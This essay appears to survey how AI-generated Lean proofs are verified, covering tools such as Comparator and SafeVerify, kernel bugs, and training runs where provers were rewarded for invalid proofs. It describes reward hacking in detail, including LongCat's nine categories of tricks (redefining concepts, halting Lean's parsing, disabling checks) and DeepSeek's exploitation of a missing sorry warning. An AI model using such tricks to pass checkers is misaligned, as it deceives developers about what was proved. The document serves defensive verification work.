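Some benchmarks use both. Hatfield (2026) described one that bans 19 words, treats every Lean warning as an error and prints the axioms. Turning warnings into errors catches `sorry`, but it can also reject a correct proof because of an unused variable, which Lean warns about too. Johan Commelin, replying to Hatfield, recommended Comparator for AI-generated proofs.

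Printing the axioms can be unreliable if the command runs in the same Lean session as the submitted file. The file can contain metaprograms, which run during compilation and can change how Lean handles the rest of the file. A metaprogram can even add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. The FRO's tool lean4checker partly addresses this by reading the compiled file and replaying its proofs in the kernel, but it doesn't verify the format of that file, which an attacker could corrupt. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends Comparator when an author might be malicious, for example in proof marketplaces, in competitions with large prizes, or when the author is an unaligned AI.

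### How Comparator checks a proof

Suppose the task is to prove that there are 25 primes below 100, with the definitions used earlier. The person setting the task writes a file called the challenge, which contains `isPrime`, `primeCount` and the theorem `count25` with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration connects them:

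```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["count25"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator then works through six steps:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a running program can change on the computer.
2. It exports the result, which means writing out the definitions and proof terms as data that another program can read.
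3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
5. It lists the axioms behind the solution's proof and rejects any that the configuration does not permit.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, with the last setting turned on, also in nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

A solution that proves `count25` with `decide +kernel` passes, but one that uses `native_decide` fails at the fifth step. A prover might also try to make the theorem easier by redefining `isPrime` to accept exactly the numbers below 25. The statement would still read `primeCount = 25`, but the fourth step would detect the changed definition.

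The export matters because any malicious code in the solution runs during compilation, inside the sandbox, while Comparator checks the solution outside it, using only the exported data. Comparator also avoids loading compiled Lean files, because Lean places their contents directly in memory, where a tampered file could do damage.

The guarantee holds only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, and if nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because that could have altered the challenge. Adamczewski and Bloom meet the second condition with two separate containers, neither with network access. The AI system works in one, with full control over its own copy of Lean and Mathlib, and Comparator runs in the other. Only the source text of the proof moves between them, so tampering with the first container does not affect the check. In Lean's setup for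 lean-eval, solvers can edit the files with their proof and its helper lemmas, while the statement, the configuration and a small file linking the two stay fixed.

Comparator's list of permitted axioms is configurable, so it could in principle enforce a weaker rule than the strict one. Allowing native evaluation this way is awkward in current versions of Lean, because the task setter can't know the names of the generated axioms in advance. Accepting every name that contains `_native` would be unsafe, because a prover could declare `False` as an axiom under such a name. Even an axiom of the right form, `e = true`, could be declared without running the program, so a safe checker that allows native evaluation would have to rerun each computation itself.

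Some tools can nevertheless be set to allow native evaluation. The documentation for *verify proof*, an online checker from the company Axiom, suggests enabling `native_decide` through an option meant for unfinished lemmas. For Lean 4.28 and earlier, the user adds the names of the compiler axioms to the list of theorems that may contain `sorry`. The same page warns that the checker misses errors and disallowed axioms inside the listed theorems.

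### SafeVerify and the two-stage rule of h1

SafeVerify does much of what Comparator does but starts from already compiled files. It replays the target and submission files in the kernel, looks for each of the target's declarations in the submission, compares the two versions, and checks the axioms. It leaves sandboxing to the user and by default does not replay imported files.

It also doesn't check for `implemented_by` and `extern`, the attributes that substitute other code for a definition. Its documentation advises users concerned about them to search the source. This gap is harmless for a mathematical theorem under the strict rule, because a substitute affects only compiled code and no compiled code from the submission contributes to the proof. The gap matters when the submission is a program that someone will run, which is the use GasStationManager had in mind.

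Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify over Comparator for h1 because SafeVerify accepts disproofs as well as proofs and because their computers did not support Comparator's sandbox. To supply the missing protection, they compile the original statement where the prover can't reach it and compile the submission in a fresh sandbox without a network connection. They still trust imported libraries.

The h1 prompt lets the model leave `sorry` in a proof while exploring, to see which goals remain, and use `native_decide` or run small programs to test whether a claim holds. But the final proof may depend only on the three standard axioms. According to the prompt, `native_decide` relies on compiled evaluation and SafeVerify will reject it. The prompt permits `decide` but advises the model to prefer "a real proof".

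The rule appears in a different form in the prompt for a second model, which summarises each failed attempt for the next one. If the prover presented `sorry`, `native_decide` or a new axiom as a finished proof, the summary must describe this as a failed approach. Moalla and colleagues class all three as cheating or gaming the verifier. That label is harsh for `native_decide`, since the computation behind it is usually correct. The instruction still makes practical sense, because any attempt that followed a summary recommending the tactic would be rejected.

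This arrangement keeps most of the benefits of native evaluation. A prover can use fast computation to find the right bound or discard a false lemma without adding the results to the trusted base, but it cannot cite the computation in a proof.

Its results put a limit on that loss for competition mathematics. With the model GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in a single run under the strict rule, so the ban can have prevented at most two proofs. The result does not show how much longer or more expensive the ban made the other proofs. Moalla and colleagues did not train the models for this, so the result also does not show what happens when the rule applies from the start of training.

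### The dispute over `native_decide`

Most written rules exclude `native_decide` without much argument. The arguments are in forum discussions, especially *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025). GasStationManager started that discussion after a prover exploited a flaw in its proof checking, and thought researchers should expect more such flaws and design training to cope with them.

Jason Rute disagreed that flaws were inevitable. He argued that there is little to attack if the trusted code is small and experts have inspected it closely. Developers can strengthen it further by using other type checkers, occasionally translating proofs into other proof assistants, and verifying the kernel. Rute proposed a standard tool that would check the kernel's result, the axioms and the statement together. Training runs could use a fast version, while published results would have to pass a thorough one.

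All of Rute's measures work on proof terms, which is the best reason to exclude native evaluation. A native axiom has no proof term, so a second kernel can check the rest of the proof but adds no confidence in the axiom.

In a later discussion, Rute (2025) wrote that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". This rule of thumb suits axioms that an author declares, since each is a new claim that a reader has to assess. It suits native axioms less well, because even the long list behind the Vasc inequality depends largely on one compiler. A reader who trusts that compiler and the code it substitutes has little reason to trust the last axiom on the list less than the first.

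On the other side, GasStationManager argued that some people need a wider trusted base, regardless of the rule for mathematics. Someone who proves a program correct and then runs it already has to trust the compiler, because a compiler bug can make the program misbehave even if the proof is correct. Refusing to trust the same compiler inside the proof therefore seems to gain little.

This argument is persuasive for an honest author but doesn't carry over well to a reward. A compiler bug that affects an ordinary program spoils that program, but the same bug in a proof by native evaluation may let a prover earn the reward for every statement. Running a program also requires the compiler to handle only that program's code correctly, whereas a reliable reward requires it to handle any code the prover might submit.

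GasStationManager's other argument was that many uses of `native_decide` are harmless. Some of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F use the tactic, and GasStationManager asked OpenAI's model o3 to explain one. The tactic was counting the elements of a small set. After that, GasStationManager felt more comfortable with the proof, and thought it might be reasonable to allow the tactic in training if the developers decide to in advance and know the risks.

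Small counts of this kind are probably harmless, but exclusion also causes the least difficulty for them, because the kernel can usually do the count itself or a short argument can replace it. The harder cases for the strict rule are computations too large for the kernel, where nobody can confirm the answer by reading the proof.

Whichever rule developers choose, it makes sense to use the same one in training and in the final evaluation. Otherwise a prover may learn to rely on a tactic that the evaluation disallows.

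### What a strict pass still leaves to trust

A proof that passes Comparator with only the standard axioms can still be wrong if the kernel is wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes such a case. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles certain recursive data types. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later.

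No rule about axioms could have caught this, since the fault was in the kernel, the program that applies the rules of the logic. A second kernel should have caught it, but the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help if people keep them up to date.

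The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports another bug from that summer, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught and the developers fixed. Lean (2026) had explained in June that it keeps several kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

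Triggering the Collatz bug also required a metaprogram, and some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can write compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel must be able to reject bad input from any source. The same objection applies to word bans. A training server that accepts only source text could still ban metaprograms as an extra barrier, but it should not rely on the ban.

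In October, de Moura (2026) announced con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. It is a kernel written in Lean together with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. "Consistent" here means that for every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts, there is a model in set theory, a mathematical structure in which they all hold. No such structure can satisfy `False`, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of it. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that the set theory behind the model is itself consistent.

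On Mathlib, the verified kernel con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

But con-leche is a Lean program, so running it requires Lean's compiler and runtime, which the strict rule keeps out of proofs. This is still safer than native evaluation, because con-leche is a fixed program and a prover can't choose what code it contains. To protect against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels has little chance of exploiting either compiler.

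Lean now ships with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean alongside the official kernel, and Comparator's `--paranoid` option checks a proof with several of them. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be complete within months. He names size as the obstacle, because the current method of exporting everything to external kernels does not scale to projects like Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has over 13 million lines, or another project with over 50 million.

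In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassures mathematicians about Lean's logic by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. Translating back requires ZFC plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Most mathematicians who accept set theory will find this a modest extra assumption.

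A more ordinary risk, also seen in miniF2F and PutnamBench, is that the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant. Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge, but someone still has to state that theorem correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. A first attempt might state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

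This error is easy to spot because the statement is short, but other statements are much longer. To understand Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the headline result. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

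Tasks that require the prover to supply a definition are especially easy to game. For example, a challenge might leave a proposition P blank and require a proof that P is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a prover can instead define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The proof uses no forbidden axiom, and every kernel accepts it. Comparator's documentation describes this trick and calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, on every such task.

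Letting provers submit disproofs helps expose faulty statements. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on problems listed as open, it disproved the formal versions of several in a few lines, which showed that those versions were wrong. One was the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which lacked a hypothesis. Grigori Perelman had proved the conjecture itself two decades ago.

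## Reports from training runs: when provers were rewarded for invalid proofs

In several published training runs, provers earned rewards for Lean files that did not prove the target theorem. The checkers used in these runs were weaker than Comparator or SafeVerify, and their gaps had little to do with `native_decide`. The reports strongly support strict checking, but they support some of the rules much better than others.

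### A sudden rise in the pass rate

*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, published by Meituan's LongCat team in March 2026, gives the most detailed account. The team's prover has 560 billion parameters and can run Lean on its drafts while it works. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed the check rose sharply. The team found this suspicious and investigated.

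The model earned the reward if its file compiled without errors or unfinished steps and the theorem in it matched the original. The model could edit everything around the theorem, including imports, definitions and helper lemmas. This freedom was useful because the model often worked by splitting a theorem into lemmas and proving them separately. But it also let the model make a hard theorem easy by changing the definitions it used.

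The team sorted the tricks it found into nine categories:

- Five change what the theorem says. The file alters the theorem itself, redefines a concept that the theorem mentions, changes a definition supplied with the problem, gives new meaning to notation such as the divisibility sign, or adds a hypothesis that applies to the whole file.
- Three interfere with how Lean processes the file. The file makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, changes Lean's syntax or commands, or switches off some of Lean's safety checks.
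- One introduces an unproved assumption, such as a new axiom.

The axiom check is aimed only at the last of these. It would also expose a file in which Lean never reached the theorem, because `#print axioms` wouldn't find it. But it misses files that change the theorem's meaning. Catching those requires comparing the statement and definitions with the originals, as Comparator does.

The team repaired the reward with a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the file, and compares it with the original problem's tree. When the team resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward, the pass rate no longer shot up. To compare the results, the team tested the cheating model from step 100 of the original run and the repaired model from step 96 of the resumed run on the same 1,024 training cases.

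| Requirement | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles without errors or unfinished steps | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also leaves the target theorem unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

By the old standard, in the second row, the cheating model scores 29 percentage points higher. But 713 of its 999 accepted proofs fail the syntax-tree check, which leaves it with far fewer proofs than the repaired model, so the tricks had displaced real proofs. The table doesn't show whether the cheating model had lost the ability to write those proofs or still had it but used the tricks instead.

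The repair only partly fixed the problem. After 16 steps with the new reward, 203 of the repaired model's 702 otherwise acceptable proofs still failed the syntax-tree check. Some failures may be harmless, because the check works on source text and treats any new notation as a violation.

The advantage formula helps explain how such a trick can become dominant. Early on, a trick may produce the only success in a group, and that success then gets the largest weight. Later, when 97.6% of attempts pass, more than half of groups of 24 would contain no failures if attempts were independent (0.976²⁴ ≈ 0.56). Those groups have no effect on the model, so training does little to move it back to real proofs.

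None of the nine categories concerns native evaluation. One of the team's published examples, a proof outline for a 1969 Putnam problem, uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The episode is therefore strong evidence for comparing statements and rejecting new axioms, but it is no evidence against `native_decide`.

Banning the word `axiom` would be too crude, because the LongCat system uses axioms itself. To save space in long proofs, it shows the model already proved lemmas as axioms, without their proofs. The prompt allows the model to cite these but not to add its own, so a checker has to distinguish the system's axioms from any the model adds.

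### A comparison with and without the fix

The LongCat team repaired its reward after the problem appeared, whereas *GAR* (2025) planned a comparison of training with and without a safeguard. GAR trains a prover together with a second model that produces statements for it to prove. When the prover corrects its own attempts, it can also rewrite the statement. The full method penalises such changes, so for comparison the experimenters trained a variant of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B without the penalty.

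Without the penalty, the prover increasingly simplified the statements, and by the fourth step it had changed 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40% throughout. The two runs were designed to differ only in the penalty, so this comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a curve that changes after a repair. But a rate approaching 40% is still high. A penalty only reduces the reward for changing a statement, whereas a checker that compares statements can withhold the reward entirely.

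### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing warning

An earlier case became public by accident. In April 2025, Ren, Shao and colleagues presented two provers in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller one solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that its proofs often made unusual use of Mathlib's theory of cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. They described this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

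Jiang (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the new model. The day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out there that both proofs leave the difficult part to a search tactic. This tactic looks for library theorems that might help and prints them as suggestions. If it can't finish the proof, it leaves a placeholder equivalent to `sorry`, and Lean normally gives a warning. In Lean 4.9, which DeepSeek used, the warning could fail to appear.

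Within days, forum participants reran the proofs and found a third faulty one among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. They also found that Lean 4.9 could finish compiling such a file without any error or `sorry` warning, even though it had never added the theorem to its list of proved results. The kernel had not accepted an invalid proof, and `#print axioms` reported the theorem as unknown.

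Replaying the file in the kernel did not expose the faulty miniF2F proof, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file and so caused no error. As Jason Rute explained, the absence of errors does not show that the proof exists. A checker has to look for the theorem by name and confirm that the kernel accepted it. SafeVerify does this, and it rejected the proof because the theorem was missing.

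Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said its checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. Ren and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of their paper that summer that the 7-billion-parameter model had used the flaw to pass several PutnamBench problems. An audit in June had already confirmed that the larger model's headline PutnamBench result did not depend on the flaw.

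Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three proofs were affected. Accounts differ on which Lean versions were affected. A forum participant found that the silent failure occurred only in Lean 4.12 and earlier, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to version 4.20.

Explanations of what the model had learned were mostly guesswork. Auguste Poiroux suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught it to flood the output with suggestions to hide earlier errors. Rute suspected it had also found a flaw in `#print axioms`, then apologised for being too sensationalist. Thomas Zhu at first thought several unrelated bugs had coincided. After finding that the detour through cardinal numbers helped suppress the warning, Zhu concluded that the model had probably discovered the flaw and exploited it.

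Zhu's conclusion is plausible, since nothing else seemed to explain the detour. But the participants had only the published proofs, not the attempts from training, so they could not tell when the pattern appeared or how often it was rewarded. Rute also reasonably objected that a model that had learned a trick for proving anything should use it everywhere, and only one of the 439 published miniF2F solutions did. Leni Aniva replied that training had perhaps not gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant.

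Even the role of reinforcement learning is less clear than the original paper suggested. The model produced the 13 extra solutions in a mode where it writes the proof without reasoning first. Ren and colleagues developed this mode through expert iteration, in which the model attempts unsolved problems and its successful attempts help train the next version. They describe the later reinforcement learning as improving the other mode, in which the model reasons before it writes.

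With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems in the direct mode and 11 in the reasoning mode. The large model solved 16 in the direct mode and 49 in the reasoning mode. The habit may therefore have come from expert iteration. This makes little difference to the choice of checker, because a wrongly accepted proof does harm under both methods. Expert iteration copies it into the training data, and reinforcement learning makes similar proofs more likely.

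While debugging the faulty proofs, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19, a newer version. For certain unfinished theorems, `#print axioms` reported no axioms. Lean still printed an error for these theorems, so a checker that looked at both errors and axioms would have rejected them.

### The same prover in a tree search

The weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are public, so its learned behavior can carry over into other researchers' work. In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used the small model in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* to run a tree search, which explores branching proof plans and makes more attempts on the promising branches. They did not train the model further, so their reward only guided the search.

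Each branch n gets the score

$$\mathrm{UCB}(n) = Q(n) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\mathrm{parent}(n))}{N(n)}}.$$

N counts the visits to a branch, so the second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Q(n) is the branch's average reward. Each reward is the sum of a language model's rating of the plan, between 0 and 1, and the share of proof attempts that compile without a visible `sorry`. With a budget of 32 attempts per problem, the search makes two attempts at a time, so one invalid proof that passes this check adds 0.5 to the reward, as much as a valid proof would.

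Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every passing proof from three provers on four benchmarks and removed any that depended on `sorryAx`. The only such proofs came from the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench, where it attempted 659 problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
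| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions. With independent attempts, quadrupling the budget added one valid solution and four invalid ones. On problems this hard, extra attempts can exploit weaknesses in the checker more often than they produce valid proofs.

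Tree search produced more invalid proofs in total than independent attempts, but also more valid ones. At 128 attempts, the invalid share was almost the same with tree search (43%) as with independent attempts (44%). Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search, which seems right, although they note that search could increase the number of invalid proofs from a model that already tends to produce them.

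It isn't clear how these proofs passed. The experiment used Lean 4.15 and Kimina Lean Server, which had flagged one of DeepSeek's published proofs as unfinished in 2025. Checking their axioms in Lean caught them. The audit looked only for `sorryAx`, so it does not show how many of the remaining proofs would fail the strict rule for using native evaluation.

### How common is it?

These reports show that provers can earn rewards for invalid proofs, and the LongCat and GAR comparisons show how the behaviour changes when developers alter the reward. We can't tell from the reports how often this happens. The LongCat team noticed because its pass rate jumped, and outsiders noticed DeepSeek's problem because two of the invalid proofs were in the appendix. A developer may never notice invalid proofs that are too rare to visibly raise the pass rate. Other developers may fix the problem without reporting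 it.

The audit by Vamshi and Yang comes closest to a comparison between provers, and its results are mixed. They found no proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a small version of Kimina-Prover that depended on `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their recommendation to use the strictest available checking in the reward doesn't depend on so strong a claim. If the check takes little compute, a modest chance of corrupting an expensive training run is enough to justify it.

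Strict checking can be slow, however, and some researchers accept errors in the reward to save time. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, found that Lean took up about 40% of each training step. They trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, and used the prediction whenever Lean had not finished in time. On a test set in which 40.8% of proofs were valid, the predictor was right 87.8% of the time and accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs. These figures imply that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones.

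After one pass through the training data, the resulting prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for one trained with Lean's verdicts alone. An imperfect reward therefore does not always ruin a run, at least when training lasts one pass and Lean still checks part of each batch. A longer run or a weaker predictor would give the prover more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

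Lean's time limit also causes errors, because some proofs that time out are valid. When Milikic and colleagues gave a sample of timed-out proofs more time, 58.1% of those that Lean could then finish checking were valid.

Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* on December 3 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which someone made the agent look sneaky.

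Breitner was discussing bugs in the kernel and in other proof checkers, which people found in unusual numbers in 2026 with the help of AI. His observation is compatible with the training reports because those provers did not need a kernel bug. In the LongCat run, the kernel could work perfectly and still check the wrong theorem. In the DeepSeek case, the kernel had not accepted the theorem, but the software around it gave no warning. That was still a fault in Lean, so Breitner's observation would be too broad if it also covered everything outside the kernel.

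The settings also differ, because Breitner was writing about agents that might choose to look for a bug instead of writing the requested proof. In training, a model that samples thousands of proofs may stumble on a gap without choosing to look for one, and the optimiser then makes similar proofs more likely. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did get past the kernel, but it came from a person working with AI, so it is weak evidence of what a prover would do unasked. It does show that people working with AI can exploit kernel bugs, so these bugs could matter more in training once developers have closed the easier gaps around the kernel.

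### False statements as alarms

Stricter checking protects against the flaws that developers know about. In May 2025, GasStationManager suggested detecting unknown flaws by including some false statements among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one of them, it must be faulty. GasStationManager also suggested including a statement together with its negation. At most one can have a valid proof, so if the checker accepts proofs of both, it must be faulty, even if nobody knows which statement is true.

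The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its hypotheses. Suppose a badly written problem assumes that x > 2 and x < 1. A prover can validly prove both x = 5 and x ≠ 5 from these assumptions, so negating only the conclusion would set off a false alarm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error of this kind in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, where no object could satisfy one problem's hypotheses.

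How well alarms work depends on how often the model cheats on them. If a fraction q of attempts at false statements exploits a flaw, the chance of at least one alarm in n independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a trick appears once in a thousand attempts, testing the model on 10 false statements with 32 attempts each has only a 27% chance of revealing it. With 100 such statements, the chance rises to 96%. A trick as common as those in the LongCat run would be detected almost immediately, provided the model also used it on false statements.

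Rute doubted that it would. Rute recalled that competitions for traditional theorem provers begin by testing whether the programs are sound. A language model may recognise an obviously false statement and not seriously try to prove it, but still try to prove a subtly false one. The best test statements would therefore be false ones that look like ordinary training problems, such as a true inequality with its constant changed just enough to make it false. The developer would need a proof that each one is false.

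GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that sets off an alarm, they might end up with models that cheat only where there is no alarm. GasStationManager did not know whether this was realistic and asked experts in reinforcement learning to comment. The danger seems greatest if alarms affect the reward, because a model that loses reward for "proving" false statements but still gains it for cheating on true ones has an incentive to tell the two apart.

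Developers can reduce this risk by using an alarm only to find the flaw, then stopping the run, repairing the checker and resuming from a version saved before the trick appeared. The LongCat team did something close to this, using the jump in its pass rate as the alarm, although the jump had already begun around the step from which the team resumed. Repeating the process many times would still favour models whose tricks don't set off an alarm, so developers would still need a strict checker alongside the alarms.

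A language model that reads proofs without access to Lean could also flag invalid proofs. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, giving each the faulty miniF2F proof from DeepSeek. Both spotted the unfinished step, but they also rejected a DeepSeek proof that Lean and SafeVerify had accepted, because they could not follow its chain of tactics. Two proofs are far too few to measure reliability, and both models are now old. Still, models that reject valid proofs this way would be better at choosing proofs for closer inspection than at deciding rewards.

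## Audits of released proofs: how many the strict rule rejects

Some developers publish the proofs behind their benchmark scores, so others can recheck them under a different rule. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) rechecked all 635 miniF2F proofs that the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover teams had released. It listed the axioms each proof depends on, using the version of Mathlib it was written for, and searched the source text for banned tactics.

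| Release | Proofs | Pass the permissive rule | Pass the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, test and validation problems | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover, test problems | 197 | 197 | 186 |
| Both | 635 | 635 | 624 |

The strict rule rejected eleven proofs, exactly those that used `native_decide`. They make up 1.7% of all the proofs and 5.6% of Kimina's. No proof in the audit depended on `sorry` or on an axiom the prover had declared.

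GasStationManager had already counted eleven such proofs in May 2025, when running SafeVerify on Kimina's solutions. Two separately written tools agree on the number, so it is probably right. A rejection doesn't mean the theorem is false, since SafeVerify also rejected a `native_decide` proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that Oleg Murk, a forum participant, gave it that same month.

### The effect on Kimina's score

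With 8,192 attempts per problem, *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) reports a score of 80.7% on miniF2F's 244 test problems, which corresponds to the 197 released proofs. If none of the eleven problems has another proof, the score falls by 4.5 percentage points:

$$\frac{197}{244} \approx 80.7\%, \qquad \frac{197-11}{244} = \frac{186}{244} \approx 76.2\%.$$

This is a small share of the total, but it is large compared with the differences between competing provers. Ren and colleagues list Kimina at 77.9%, or 190 problems, with 1,024 attempts, so eight times as many attempts solved only seven more problems. They list their own large DeepSeek model, in the mode where it writes proofs without reasoning first, at 78.3% with 8,192 attempts. That is below Kimina's published score but above its 76.2% under the strict rule. The choice of rule could therefore reverse the order of the two provers, provided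 the DeepSeek proofs from that mode also pass the strict rule.

The true loss is probably smaller than 4.5 points, because the release has only one proof for each problem. Kimina may have found other proofs among its 8,192 attempts, and a single one without `native_decide` would be enough to keep the problem in the score. If one attempt in a thousand gave such a proof, the chance of at least one in the full run would be 1 − 0.999⁸¹⁹², or about 99.97%. At one in 20,000, it would be about 34%. The strict score for the original run is therefore between 76.2% and 80.7%, and finding the exact figure would require checking the discarded attempts.

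Training under the strict rule would probably reduce the loss further, since it would reward only proofs that the rule accepts. But 4.5 points is a worst-case estimate that the actual loss could exceed, because a different reward produces a different model. If the only successful proof in a training group used `native_decide`, the model would learn nothing from that group under the strict rule, and could in principle do worse on other problems as well. A large loss from this effect seems unlikely, since DeepSeek's model reached 88.9% on the same test set with no native evaluation in any of its proofs, although that model is also about nine times the size of Kimina's.

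### What the eleven proofs compute

GasStationManager described only one of the eleven in detail, the one that uses `native_decide` to count the elements of a small set. The others must also contain a finite computation, since `native_decide` works only by running one. That computation could be a small step in a longer argument or a search that replaces the argument.

All eleven problems very likely have proofs that satisfy the strict rule. They come from competitions and courses where people solve them by hand, and GasStationManager's agent later removed `native_decide` from the few Kimina solutions it tried. DeepSeek's proofs also suggest this. Ren and colleagues used the Kimina team's corrected version of miniF2F with one more change to the test set, so the two provers worked on nearly identical statements. DeepSeek proved 217 of the 244 under the strict rule. If it failed on the eleven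 at its average rate, it missed only about one of them.

DeepSeek did especially well on problems where one would expect finite computations, solving 65 of the 68 in number theory. Several of the eleven could still be among its 27 failures, for example if they are counting problems from the AMC, an American school competition. DeepSeek missed ten of the 45 AMC problems.

One DeepSeek proof shows what it can cost to count a set without compiled code. The problem, from miniF2F's validation set, asks how many positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors:

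```lean
theorem mathd_numbertheory_221 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x : ℕ, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x < 1000 ∧ x.divisors.card = 3) :
    S.card = 11
```

The numbers with exactly three divisors are the squares of primes, since the divisors of p² are 1, p and p². Because 31² = 961 and 37² = 1,369, the count is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. DeepSeek's proof mentions these primes but also relies on `rfl`, a tactic that proves an equation by having Lean compute both sides. In the forum discussion that Jiang started, RexWang reported that the proof took minutes and about 17.8 GB of memory to check. It did not finish on another participant's laptop with 16 GB. GasStationManager also failed to compile it at first, then succeeded on a machine with more memory, where SafeVerify found only the three standard axioms.

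Compiled code could do this count almost instantly. The proof passes the strict rule, but it would probably have earned no reward on a training server with 16 GB per proof. RexWang found that the same problem needed little time or memory in a newer version of Lean, so the time and memory used were partly due to the software. Whether a proof by kernel evaluation counts as a success can depend on the checker's hardware and version as well as its list of axioms.

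### The missing DeepSeek proof

Yang and colleagues found no unfinished proofs in DeepSeek's miniF2F release because they audited a corrected version. Forum participants had found one the year before in the original release, which had 439 solutions, 217 for test problems and 222 for validation problems. The unfinished proof was in the validation set. In August 2025, GasStationManager noticed that DeepSeek had updated the release along with its paper and that the file was gone. That left 438 solutions, the number that Yang and colleagues audited.

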